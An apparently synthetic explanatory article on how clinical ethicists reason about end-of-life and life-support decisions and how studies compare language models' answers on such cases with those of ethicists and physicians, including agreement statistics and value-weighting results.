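# Language models on end-of-life and treatment-withdrawal cases, compared with bioethicists

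## End-of-life decisions and how clinical ethicists reason about them

End-of-life decisions are choices about which treatments a gravely ill patient should start, keep or forgo. Many concern life-sustaining treatment, such as ventilation, dialysis or tube feeding, without which doctors expect the patient to die. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, decisions to withhold or withdraw such treatment lead to at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units, and only about 5% of the patients can make the decision themselves, so someone else usually has to. When relatives and staff disagree or don't know what to do, many hospitals let them call a clinical ethicist, who is trained to advise staff, patients and families on ethical conflicts in care. Researchers now give similar cases to large language models, the AI programs behind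 chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the answers with those of ethicists or physicians.

Most of the cases are of four kinds. Under a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, staff do not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops, but all other treatment can continue. Disputes about medical futility start when clinicians claim that a treatment cannot achieve its aim or a benefit worth having. Guidelines now often use the phrase "potentially inappropriate treatment" instead. In decisions about life support, staff either withhold a treatment (never start it) or withdraw it (stop it after it has started). In palliative sedation, doctors use drugs to lower a dying patient's consciousness to relieve suffering that nothing else relieves.

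### What a clinical ethicist does

Ethics consultation, a request for advice on a particular case, began in the United States in the 1970s, when transplants, intensive care and life-support machines raised new questions for medicine. Faihs (2025), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, adds that since 1992 the Joint Commission has required the American hospitals it accredits to have some way to handle ethical questions. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a national sample in 2017–2018 and found that 86.3% of general hospitals had a consultation service. They estimated that hospitals did 68,000 case consultations a year, with a median of three per hospital.

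An earlier round of the same survey, in 1999–2000, found that only 5% of the people doing ethics consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and Fox and colleagues found no change in their level of education since. So a "clinical ethicist" may be a full-time specialist with a doctorate, or a nurse, chaplain or physician who sits on the hospital's ethics committee. A study that compares a model with ethicists may include either kind.

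Anyone with a stake in the patient's care can ask for a consultation. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's main professional body, lists patients, relatives, surrogates (people who decide for patients who cannot), staff and administrators in its draft *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. At one large German university hospital, though, most requests came from doctors. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) reviewed all 243 consultations there between 2008 and 2019. Physicians requested 81% of them, relatives 9.5%, nurses 4.9%, and a patient only one. About four in five concerned end-of-life decisions, alone or with other issues.

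The subject of disagreement seems to depend on the setting. Fiester (2024), in *Surrogate Wars*, cites an American analysis by Hauschildt and DeVries in which 63% of consultations involved a dispute between surrogates and staff. In two thirds of those disputes, the staff wanted to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment and the surrogate wanted it to continue. The pattern was mostly reversed in two German neurology departments. Ilse, Alt-Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology*, counted 16 cases that began with a conflict, and in 11 of them the patient's representatives rejected a treatment that the doctors had proposed. The German numbers are tiny, but they are evidence that families do not always want more treatment.

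Once called, the ethicist reads the record, talks to the people involved, and works out which facts are missing and which values conflict. Byrnes and Robinson (2025) are sceptical about handing this work to software. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* explains that the work is hard because clinicians must benefit their patients, respect their wishes, protect them from harm, and use resources fairly, and these duties have no fixed ranking. Ethicists handle this partly by comparing cases. Byrnes and Robinson describe a case on which one of them advised, that of a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who had begun refusing his antiretroviral drugs. Staff can sometimes justify forcing a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient, but the team decided against force here because they would have had to use it twice a day, indefinitely, and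 the drugs would do him lasting good only if he cooperated.

Ethics consultants' advice is usually non-binding and often contains no verdict. ASBH's draft says that consultants most commonly make recommendations about process, such as "convene another family meeting in one week's time", and warns them against picking one course when several are ethically acceptable. In the hospital that Schmitz and colleagues studied, 55.5% of consultations with a recorded outcome ended in a recommendation, always because the person asking wanted one. Physicians received one in 62% of their requests, compared with 26% for everyone else.

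When consultants recommend something about treatment, the options are roughly to continue it, run a time-limited trial (treatment for an agreed period, then a review against agreed signs of success or failure), limit it by ruling out certain steps, or withdraw it. Ilse and colleagues counted 27 consultations on 24 patients. In 16, the consultants advised carrying out or continuing treatment, often with a time limit and a date for re-evaluation, and often with a DNR or do-not-intubate order. In eight, they advised limiting treatment. The other three ended with no clear proposal or with a set of scenarios to discuss later. So human consultants recommend continuing treatment quite often, and many of their answers don't fit a choice between "continue" and "stop".

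### The order of authority

Ethicists in the United States and similar systems start from an order of authority, which tells them whose word to look for and when to move on to the next source:

1. The decision of a capable patient. A well-informed patient who has decision-making capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh the choice, may refuse any treatment, even if the family or the doctors disagree. The right is lopsided, since ASBH's draft adds that neither patients nor surrogates can demand treatment that clinicians do not consider medically indicated.
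2. An advance directive, in which the patient set down wishes earlier. AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's ethics code, covers oral as well as written directives. *Ethical and Legal Concerns Associated With Withdrawing Mechanical Circulatory Support* distinguishes the living will, which contains instructions, from the health care power of attorney, which names a surrogate; some documents do both. Clinicians should follow the instructions unless they are unreasonable.
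3. The surrogate's substituted judgment. Here the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have decided. The AMA code points to the patient's recorded preferences, views about how life should be lived, life story, and attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures.
4. The patient's best interests, if nobody knows the patient's preferences and values or can reasonably infer them. The code names four considerations: the pain and suffering that the intervention brings, the degree of benefit and its likelihood, any impairments that may result, and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

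*Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes this as the standard view in most legal statutes, but notes that surrogates often depart from it in practice. In the United States, courts developed much of the law. According to *End-of-life considerations in the ICU in Japan*, the case of Karen Quinlan, a woman in a vegetative state on a ventilator, prompted California to pass the first law on withdrawing life support in 1976, and later rulings, including Conroy (1985) and Cruzan (1990), established that patients' right to refuse treatment can survive the loss of the ability to consent. Law and custom differ elsewhere. When Nagao, Kadooka and Asai (2014) described practice in Japan in *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan*, the legal standing of living wills there was unclear and doctors traditionally conferred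 with the family.

The substituted judgment and best-interests standards usually give the same answer, but they differ when a patient would have chosen something that other people think is bad for them. A surrogate who applies substituted judgment has to report that choice anyway. According to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*, most Australian statutes now require this, even where the decision would fail a best-interests test.

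Best interests is also the standard that critics trust least. Fiester argues that it began as a bare method for weighing benefits and burdens, and that clinicians have since added their own views about when a life is worth prolonging. These include the views that death can be better than severe cognitive impairment and that extending biological life is not in itself a medical benefit. A minority of American families reject them. Her evidence is mostly a close reading of case descriptions and commentary, so it supports the claim that clinicians hold these values better than it shows how many do. Still, these differences in values mean that two careful people can apply the best-interests standard to the same patient and reach opposite answers.

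The standard used to decide a case also seems to affect the advice. In the German neurology series, seven of the 11 consultations decided by the patient's own will led to a limit on treatment, while eight of the ten decided by best interests led to continued treatment. Doctors had often been unsure of the prognosis, and when the patient's wishes are also unclear, continuing for a while leaves them free to carry on or stop later. Anyone checking whether a model recommends too much treatment therefore has to know what the case description included about the patient's wishes.

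### A worked case

Suppose a woman of 71 is unconscious on a ventilator after a stroke. Three years ago she signed a living will refusing long-term ventilation. Her son, her only close relative, tells the doctors that he wants everything done. (The case is invented, but its ingredients are ordinary.)

The ethicist first asks whether the patient can decide for herself. She can't now, so the next question is whether she might be able to soon. If the neurologist expects her to wake within days with her understanding intact, the sensible advice is to keep her on the ventilator and ask her then. Ilse and colleagues report a consultation in which treatment continued because the patient had a realistic chance of recovering enough to choose. Suppose the neurologist sees no such chance in this case.

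The living will comes next, and here the prognosis matters more than the document. She refused long-term ventilation, but not a week of it. If the neurologist is confident that she will need the machine for many months or permanently, her refusal covers the situation and settles the main question. If it is too early to tell, her refusal doesn't apply yet, and the natural recommendation is a time-limited trial of, say, ten days, with the signs of progress agreed beforehand and the son present when the doctors set them. Real directives often don't clearly fit the situation. Of the 24 German patients, 14 had no directive, five had one that clearly did not fit, two had one that was unclear, and only three had one that settled what happened.

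The son may well be the right surrogate, either as next of kin or as the person his mother named, but the ethicist will ask him what she would say if she could see herself now. "I can't lose her" is not evidence of that. If he reported that last winter, after her sister came home from four months on a ventilator, his mother told him she regretted signing the form, the ethicist would have reason to doubt that the document still reflects her wishes. The ethicist would then want to know who else heard her say it and whether her doctor had noted anything. If the son has no such evidence, he is asking for something his mother refused in writing. Under the AMA code, a surrogate's decision that is clearly not what the patient would have decided is a ground for consulting an ethics committee.

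The best-interests standard doesn't apply here because she refused treatment in her directive. Her son may say that it must be better for her to live. He and the doctors would have to debate that, considering pain, likely benefit and impairment, only if she had left no directive and nobody could say what she valued.

An ethicist would probably still recommend a meeting before recommending that the ventilator be withdrawn, since the son may have misunderstood the prognosis or may think that stopping the machine means stopping care. ASBH's draft lists clearer communication of the clinical facts among the ways to handle an entrenched conflict. If the prognosis stands and the son has nothing to add about her wishes, the advice is to withdraw ventilation, keep her comfortable, and give him time to be there. If he still objects, the dispute can go through the hospital's procedure, with the courts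 as a last resort.

Giving in to the son here also means continuing treatment, so a researcher can't tell from this case alone whether someone defers to families or prefers treatment. The researcher would also need the reverse case, in which the patient wanted to continue treatment and a relative wants to stop it.

### What people ask, and how often consultants see it differently

Nagao and colleagues analysed all 60 requests that a free national ethics consultation service in Japan received between October 2006 and October 2011. Clinicians, and sometimes patients or relatives, sent in a form by e-mail or fax. A team of volunteers, typically three to five people from clinical ethics, medicine, nursing, law and psychology, discussed each request by e-mail and usually sent written advice within a week.

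Life-and-death decisions for patients who lacked capacity made up 27 of the 60 requests, the largest group. Nine were about patients who refused treatment, three about how to explain a do-not-resuscitate order and obtain consent to it, two about terminal sedation, and two about patients who demanded useless treatment. The rest covered topics such as placebos and truth-telling about a diagnosis.

The study then compared what each client thought should happen with what the team advised. The two agreed in 10 cases, reached the same conclusion for different reasons in 16, and disagreed in nine. Two cases were classed as "other". The largest category, with 23 cases, was "withheld", meaning that either the client had no clear opinion or the team declined to give one. Client and team therefore reached the same conclusion in about three-quarters of the 35 cases where their positions could be compared,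 though in most of those 26 cases their reasons differed. They agreed at least partly in 12 of the 17 cases where the patient had capacity, compared with 14 of the 37 where the patient lacked capacity or the form left it uncertain.

Clients and consultants gave consistently different reasons. Clients looked at whether the family had a consistent preference and how to manage the patient safely. Consultants asked whether the family was a valid surrogate, what the patient would probably have wanted, and what was in the patient's best interest. In one case, a patient in their eighties with severe pneumonia had come off a ventilator, asked to be allowed to die, and then needed ventilation again. The family did not want it resumed. The client, concerned about suffocation, favoured a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) and more ventilation. The consultants doubted that the patient could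 survive. They advised staff to confirm the family's wishes and, if possible, the patient's, and to use sedation for distress if the patient was not intubated.

The consultants also did not always support what a capable patient asked for. A man in his sixties with advanced kidney cancer had agreed to stop treatment before entering a hospice, then changed his mind. His family suggested giving him saline and calling it a drug. The team supported stopping the cancer treatment because it could no longer help him, and rejected the placebo because it would deceive him.

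Two of the three authors worked in the university department that administered the service, so they were partly studying their own side's reasoning. The teams knew only what the client had written on the form and could not ask follow-up questions, which the paper gives as the reason so many opinions were recorded as "withheld".

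## How models are compared with ethicists, and the overall results

The Japanese study could measure disagreement because clients and consultants had judged the same requests. Researchers compare models with people in the same way. They write a case, give it to a model and to some people (or look up a reference answer), and score how closely the answers match. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result.

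Most of the numbers below come from four studies. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) asked ethicists to grade answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) had three models write ethics questions and then compared the models' answers with physicians'. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic compared three models with a panel of physicians on yes/no questions. In the most recent and most elaborate study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built a test called VALUEPRISM to estimate how much weight models and physicians put on different values.

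| Study | Cases | Form of answer | Models | Human comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and colleagues | 8 vignettes | Written answer | GPT-4 | 6 ethicists, who graded the answers |
| Soffer and colleagues | 1,248 questions, of which each physician answered about a tenth | Multiple choice | GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | 12 practising physicians |
| Mugu and colleagues | 44 vignettes | Yes or no | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 70B | 5 physicians; the majority answer counts |
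| Chandak and colleagues | 50 vignettes | One of two options | 12 models in January 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 | 25 physicians in the United States |

Only Balas and colleagues used ethicists. The other three studies used physicians, who may never have done an ethics consultation. All of the studies except Chandak and colleagues' tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show how current systems perform.

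### Cases, prompts and yardsticks

A vignette is a short written case used as a test item. It contains facts that an ethicist would normally have to dig out, and it reflects its author's idea of a dilemma. Mugu and colleagues adapted theirs from a textbook of cases in ethics and law and from their own clinical experience. For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote every vignette, and the researchers used simulated reviewers instead of a real clinician and bioethicist in the first rounds of criticism. The paper lists this as a limitation because the scenarios may reflect the model's assumptions about what counts as a dilemma.

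Chandak and colleagues also used a model, but had physicians check its output. GPT-5.2 drafted cases from examples in the medical literature, and 287 drafts passed the automatic checks. Physicians reviewed 110 of these and rejected 60, often because the patient's capacity or the surrogate's authority already settled the matter. Rejecting such cases is sensible in a test of value conflicts, but it removes the cases that the order of authority alone decides. Physicians would probably have rejected the worked example of the woman with the living will once her prognosis was clear. So nobody can use VALUEPRISM to check whether a model follows a valid advance directive.

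The prompt sets the model's role and the kind of answer it should give. Chandak and colleagues told each model that it was an experienced physician advising a patient, and that it had to recommend one of two options even if both were problematic. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, took a looser approach with Google's Gemini and got very different behaviour. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports that he gave Gemini a series of hypothetical cases, including one in which neither the family nor the team could decide between hospice and aggressive treatment. Gemini recommended an ethics consultation every time, and its answers became less certain as he added detail.

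Newer models may make recommendations more readily. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the options. But their models were given two options and Klugman's were given none, so the format could explain much of the difference. Schmitz and colleagues found that human consultants often give no recommendation. The two-option format also excludes middle courses such as a time-limited trial, and this exclusion matters most in cases about withdrawing life support.

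Some researchers score models against an answer key instead of people's judgments, and the results vary widely. In BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025), ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on a medical ethics test, beating the vast majority of the students, medico-legal advisers and clinicians who had taken it. Its reasoning drew on topics such as theft, fraud and publication guidelines, so much of the test was probably about professional conduct and not bedside decisions. In *CardioBench* (2026), a set of tests on heart medicine, models averaged 17.34% on five-option ethics questions, where random guessing would get 20%, and the best model, Grok 4.3, reached 20.47%. The paper lists several possible causes, including hard or ambiguous questions, errors in the answer key and real failures of reasoning, and calls for experts to check each item. The large gap between the two papers' scores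 is probably due more to differences between the tests than to differences between the models.

Scoring against an answer key also can't test whether a model noticed the problem that would have made someone call an ethicist. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) is a benchmark built from textbooks and published clinical cases. On its practice cases, most models gave technically correct information but did not point out the conflict between principles that an ethics consultant would have flagged.

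Other studies use a much smaller human comparison, or none. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* compares models with one another on 60 dilemmas. University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a trial of five chatbots on three scenarios, one of them about withdrawing care. Few larger comparisons with trained ethicists have been done so far. In August 2026, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* reported only that its researchers had started working with clinical ethics committees at academic medical centres.

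### Agreement by chance

Counting how often the model and the people gave the same answer can be a very misleading way to score agreement when one answer is more common than the other.

In 21 of the 27 German neurology consultations that Ilse and colleagues reviewed, everyone involved agreed on the outcome. Thirteen of those 21 ended in a recommendation to carry out or continue treatment, seven in a recommendation to limit it, and one in a set of scenarios. (The totals of 16 and eight given earlier also include consultations that ended without consensus.) A model that answered "continue" to every case without reading it would match the consultants in 13 of the 20 cases with a clear recommendation, or 65%.

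Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The model's answer is "continue" in 100% of cases and the consultants' answer is "continue" in 65%, so the agreement expected by chance is 1 × 0.65 + 0 × 0.35 = 0.65. The observed agreement is also 0.65, so kappa is 0.

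Suppose another model says "continue" in ten of the cases and "limit" in the other ten. It matches the consultants on eight of their 13 "continue" cases and five of their seven "limit" cases, which is again 13 matches, or 65%. But the expected agreement is now 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3. The two models have the same raw score, but only the second agrees with the consultants more often than expected by chance.

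Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The second model limited treatment in five cases where the consultants continued it, and continued it in two where they limited it. Judging whether models recommend too much treatment requires those two counts as well as the kappa.

### Results from the 2024 and 2025 studies

Balas and colleagues' panel of ethicists rated GPT-4's answers 4.1 out of 5 on average. They rated its clarity (4.7 for technical, 4.4 for non-technical) higher than its depth and acceptability (both 3.8). They commented that GPT-4 could identify and explain the key issues but misapplied some moral principles and struggled with nuance, especially where a case depended on relationships or on the values of the people involved.

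The 4.1 is hard to interpret without a matching score for advice that an ethicist wrote. The raters also didn't agree very well. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.54, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.71. The scores are averages over all eight vignettes, so they give no separate result for end-of-life cases.

Mugu and colleagues' results look bad for the models at first, then very good. Their 44 cases covered informed consent, capacity, occupational exposure, training needs, treatment refusal, patient preferences and confidentiality. They labelled none as end-of-life cases, though refusal and capacity often come up in end-of-life care. In one vignette, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attacks has chest pain, is fully oriented, and refuses to go to hospital.

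| Model | Matches with physician majority, before prompt changes | Kappa | Matches after | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

Gemini's 22 matches are what chance alone would produce. Disagreement among the physicians can't explain this, because the five agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77). The three models also agreed well with one another (0.73), but their answers differed from the physicians'.

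One published exchange with Gemini contains a plain mistake. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, and a teacher brings her to the emergency department. The surgery is not urgent, and the question is whether the surgeon can go ahead. Gemini's answer was yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The answer did not address who has the authority to consent, which for a child is normally a parent.

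The researchers reworked the prompts until they could not reduce the number of mismatches any further. For the girl with the broken elbow, they had ChatGPT refine the question, and the new version asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". Gemini then answered no. But the new wording points to the answer, and someone has to know that consent is the issue before they can write it. The improved scores show that people who already know the right answers can get a model to give them, which is less useful to a clinician who doesn't know them. The scores also come from the same 44 cases that the researchers used to tune the prompts, so a fresh set of cases would have been a much better test.

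Soffer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Each of their three models wrote two questions in each of four categories for all 52 sub-subjects of the American College of Physicians' ethics manual, for a total of 416 questions per model. Twelve physicians from different specialties and countries each answered 125 of these questions. Physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time, physicians and models agreed 57.9% of the time, and the models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

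Models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The physicians did not share a single view, so a model could hardly have scored much higher on this measure.

Physician-assisted suicide and euthanasia was among the sub-subjects on which models agreed least (63.9%, compared with 93.1% for expert witnesses). Soffer and colleagues also describe questions about autonomy and end-of-life care on which all the models picked the same answer while the physicians were divided. They don't report an overall agreement rate between physicians and models for end-of-life questions, so the study doesn't show how much the two groups differed on them overall.

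### How VALUEPRISM infers values from choices

Chandak and colleagues assume that medicine has no single correct way to weigh its values, so they don't mark any answer as right or wrong. They use principlism, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's framework of four principles: respect for autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (benefit), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness). The framework doesn't rank these principles, which makes an ethicist's work hard. VALUEPRISM estimates the ranking that a person or model uses in practice.

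Every option in every case has a tag for each principle. It promotes the principle (+1), is neutral (0) or violates it (−1). Subtracting the tags of option 2 from those of option 1 gives a difference for each principle, between −2 and +2. The statistical model then assumes that

log-odds of choosing option 1 = (wA × dA) + (wB × dB) + (wN × dN) + (wJ × dJ)

where each d is the difference for one principle and each w is the weight that the decision-maker puts on it. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split.

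In an invented case, withdrawing a ventilator promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and continuing it does the reverse. The difference, withdrawing minus continuing, is +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on beneficence has log-odds of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for withdrawal, and so chooses it about 65% of the time. With the weights swapped, the figure falls to 35%. The researchers work backwards from the choices in all 50 cases to find the weights that fit them best.

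The last step turns the weights into four shares that add up to 100%. If the other two weights in the example are zero, the first decision-maker's shares are about 62% for autonomy, 20% for beneficence and 9% for each of the other two. The conversion stretches the differences by an amount that depends on a setting the researchers calibrated on 500 simulated decision-makers. A 6% share for autonomy therefore means that the autonomy tags did little to predict a model's choices compared with the other tags, not that the model went against the patient's wishes 94% of the time.

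### What VALUEPRISM found

The researchers gave each case to each of the 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times on at least half of the cases, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times on about 82% of cases. The physicians agreed much less with one another. On 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes, and the kappa for the whole panel was only 0.244. The average correlation between how inconsistent a model's answers were on a case and how divided the physicians were on it was almost exactly zero.

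The comparison is a bit unfair because each physician answered each case only once. A single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent as a model. Chandak and colleagues worry about what happens at scale. On a case that splits doctors 55 to 45, patients will get different advice depending on which doctor they see, and those who doubt the advice can ask for a second opinion. If everyone consults the same model, they will probably all get the same answer.

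In most cases, a model would give the same recommendation nine or ten times out of ten, but its explanations don't reveal this consistency. Models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing, and they averaged 0.86 out of 1 on a measure of how fully they covered the competing values. A reader who saw one such answer could easily think the case was a close call for the model.

As in Soffer and colleagues' study, models agreed with one another more than with people. Pairs of models picked the same option on 60% to 92% of cases, pairs of physicians on 38% to 82%, and pairs of one model and one physician on 28% to 76%.

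The value profiles show where some of the difference may come from:

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
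| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from the pooled physician profile, and compared that with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range that covered 95% of physicians. The other four were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Autonomy made up only 6.1% to 12.8% of these four models' profiles.

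The paper's main finding is that most models fall within the physicians' range, but two results are less reassuring. All 12 models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it less than 16.7%, the lowest share for any individual physician. In an alternative statistical model that treats physicians as a group with shared tendencies, eight of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had a probability above 85% of lying further from the physicians' average than 95% of physicians do. Chandak and colleagues think this method may flag more models because it draws the physicians' profiles closer together.

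The shares are uncertain because they depend on how the cases were tagged, and physicians often disagreed about the tags. Eight physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them gave the same tag only 59% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. So there is decent evidence that some models weigh the values differently from this panel, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

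Another experiment tested whether wording drove the answers of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). When Chandak and colleagues rephrased the parts of each case that expressed a value, fewer than 9% of answers changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the same question. When they reversed the meaning of those parts, for example so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B, 23% of answers changed. They take this as evidence that models respond to values and not to surface wording, which seems right. But more than three-quarters of answers stayed the same after a reversal. Sometimes that is appropriate, because other facts in the case may outweigh the one that changed. It would still be useful to know how often answers stayed the same when the reversed fact was a patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment.

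The published VALUEPRISM results don't show how models compare with ethicists on end-of-life cases, because Chandak and colleagues don't count those cases or report results for them separately. The cases range over critical care, palliative care, transplants, psychiatry, genetics and other fields, and at least one, about a premature newborn on a ventilator, concerns life support. A low share for autonomy might come mostly from cases about psychiatric detention or infectious disease. It also wouldn't necessarily mean more treatment, because beneficence can favour comfort care for a dying patient.

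The 25 physicians used as the benchmark were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, who gave about an hour each. Nobody asked whether they had formal ethics training. Their answers show how some American doctors decide, which isn't necessarily how an ethicist would advise.

Results also go out of date quickly. On 25 July 2026 the researchers ran the same 50 cases on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2, and its usual answer differed from GPT-5.2's on six of them. The share for autonomy roughly doubled and the share for justice fell by more than half, putting the model just inside the physicians' range. A hospital that had vetted GPT-5.2 would have received different advice on about one case in eight after the upgrade, without anyone deciding to change the advice.

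### METHAD, and whether agreement amounts to expertise

People tried to automate ethics advice before chatbots. In 2022, Lukas Meier and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published METHAD, an algorithm that applies the four principles to cases. It uses fuzzy cognitive maps, which are networks of weighted links between the factors in a case. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the team wanted to find out whether algorithms could solve such problems and whether that would be desirable. One example was whether a patient should be able to refuse treatment that would probably extend their life. The team concluded that machines were not ready to pass judgment on real patients.

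Klugman told Kusterbeck that METHAD could handle only fairly simple cases and disagreed with human ethicists about 25% of the time. We can't tell how much better than chance that is without knowing how often METHAD and the ethicists each recommended each option. Meier later compared METHAD with ChatGPT in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*. The two systems differed in the form of their inputs and outputs, how easily people could interpret them, and the kinds of mistakes they made. He thought an ideal system would combine the two.

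Many bioethicists would deny that matching ethicists on every vignette made a future model an expert. One reason is that people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, as clients and consultants did in 16 of the Japanese cases, and an answer that is right for a bad reason may go wrong in the next case. Another is that a lot of an ethicist's skill lies in work that vignettes leave out, such as talking to patients, representatives and staff. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics centre at a Washington hospital, told Kusterbeck that these conversations very often resolve disagreements that had seemed entrenched, or turn up facts that change the answer.

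*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites three studies in which people judged models' moral advice to be better than that of professional ethicists. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study that compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Online participants, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy all saw no significant difference in the value of the advice. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, which describes pilot work with 20 of the column's dilemmas, the researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not drive the ratings.

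This is evidence that models write advice that people, including some with relevant experience, find useful. I don't think it's strong evidence about how models would do in a hospital, though. Someone who writes to a newspaper column has already selected the facts, and the advice only has to satisfy one reader. Readers can also find advice useful when it's wrong. In end-of-life disputes, the parties often disagree about the facts as well as the values.

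Soffer and colleagues suggest that if experts' own principles are open to interpretation, a model that applies them the same way each time could be a useful consultant. But a model can be consistently wrong, and Chandak and colleagues' data make consistency look more like a risk, because a model would apply the same contestable weighting of values to thousands of patients. Soffer and colleagues partly concede the point, adding that disagreement among physicians may reflect several legitimate values.

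Better vignette scores wouldn't answer the separate objection about authority. Byrnes and Robinson argue against automated recommendations on grounds of both transparency and authority. METHAD could show which principles were involved but couldn't explain its answer. Language models write fluent explanations, but VALUEPRISM's results give reason to doubt that a balanced explanation shows how firmly the model will give the same recommendation. Klugman argues that an AI can never be a moral agent because it will never have to live with having helped to end a life. Meier asks who would be legally responsible, the programmers or the staff who used the tool. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by Relias Media, asks whether such tools should have to go through the same training as certified human consultants.

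Some of these objections have decent replies. Human ethics advice is also usually non-binding, so a model that only advised would need less authority than the objection assumes. The American hospital survey found that few human consultants have a specialist qualification. Gavin Enck, a clinical ethicist in Ohio, argues that patients and ethicists should want AI as a decision aid because it could catch errors and biases in human judgment, though he doesn't expect it to settle every case.

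These replies work best when an ethicist can check them. Byrnes and Robinson point out that the software will appeal most to administrators of rural or underfunded hospitals, for whom a licence costs much less than a trained specialist. Those hospitals may have nobody to notice that a model has misread a case. Klugman also worries that clinicians who dislike an ethicist's answer will turn to a model instead, since an algorithm is easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart.

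## Do-not-resuscitate orders and medical futility

A test question that treats a do-not-resuscitate order as a yes-or-no choice leaves out distinctions that hospitals make. According to *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments*, doctors at Stanford University Hospital chose among four code statuses between 2009 and 2013. Full Code, the default, put no limits on resuscitation. Partial Code ruled out particular steps, such as chest compressions, defibrillation or intubation. DNR ruled out resuscitation, and Comfort Care meant that staff would treat only symptoms.

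Relatives may not know that a DNR order leaves all other treatment in place, and some may refuse it because they think the doctors will stop trying to help the patient. Healthcare professionals treat resuscitation and other life support as separate choices. *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* reports a Swiss survey of people who regularly take part in resuscitations, in which 54.6% wanted a DNR order for themselves and 61.9% would refuse a ventilator if they were severely ill and could not breathe.

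### Who disagrees with whom

When a family wants a patient's DNR order reversed, the patient's own refusal stands under the order of authority unless someone has evidence that she changed her mind. Such a change is quite possible. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable.

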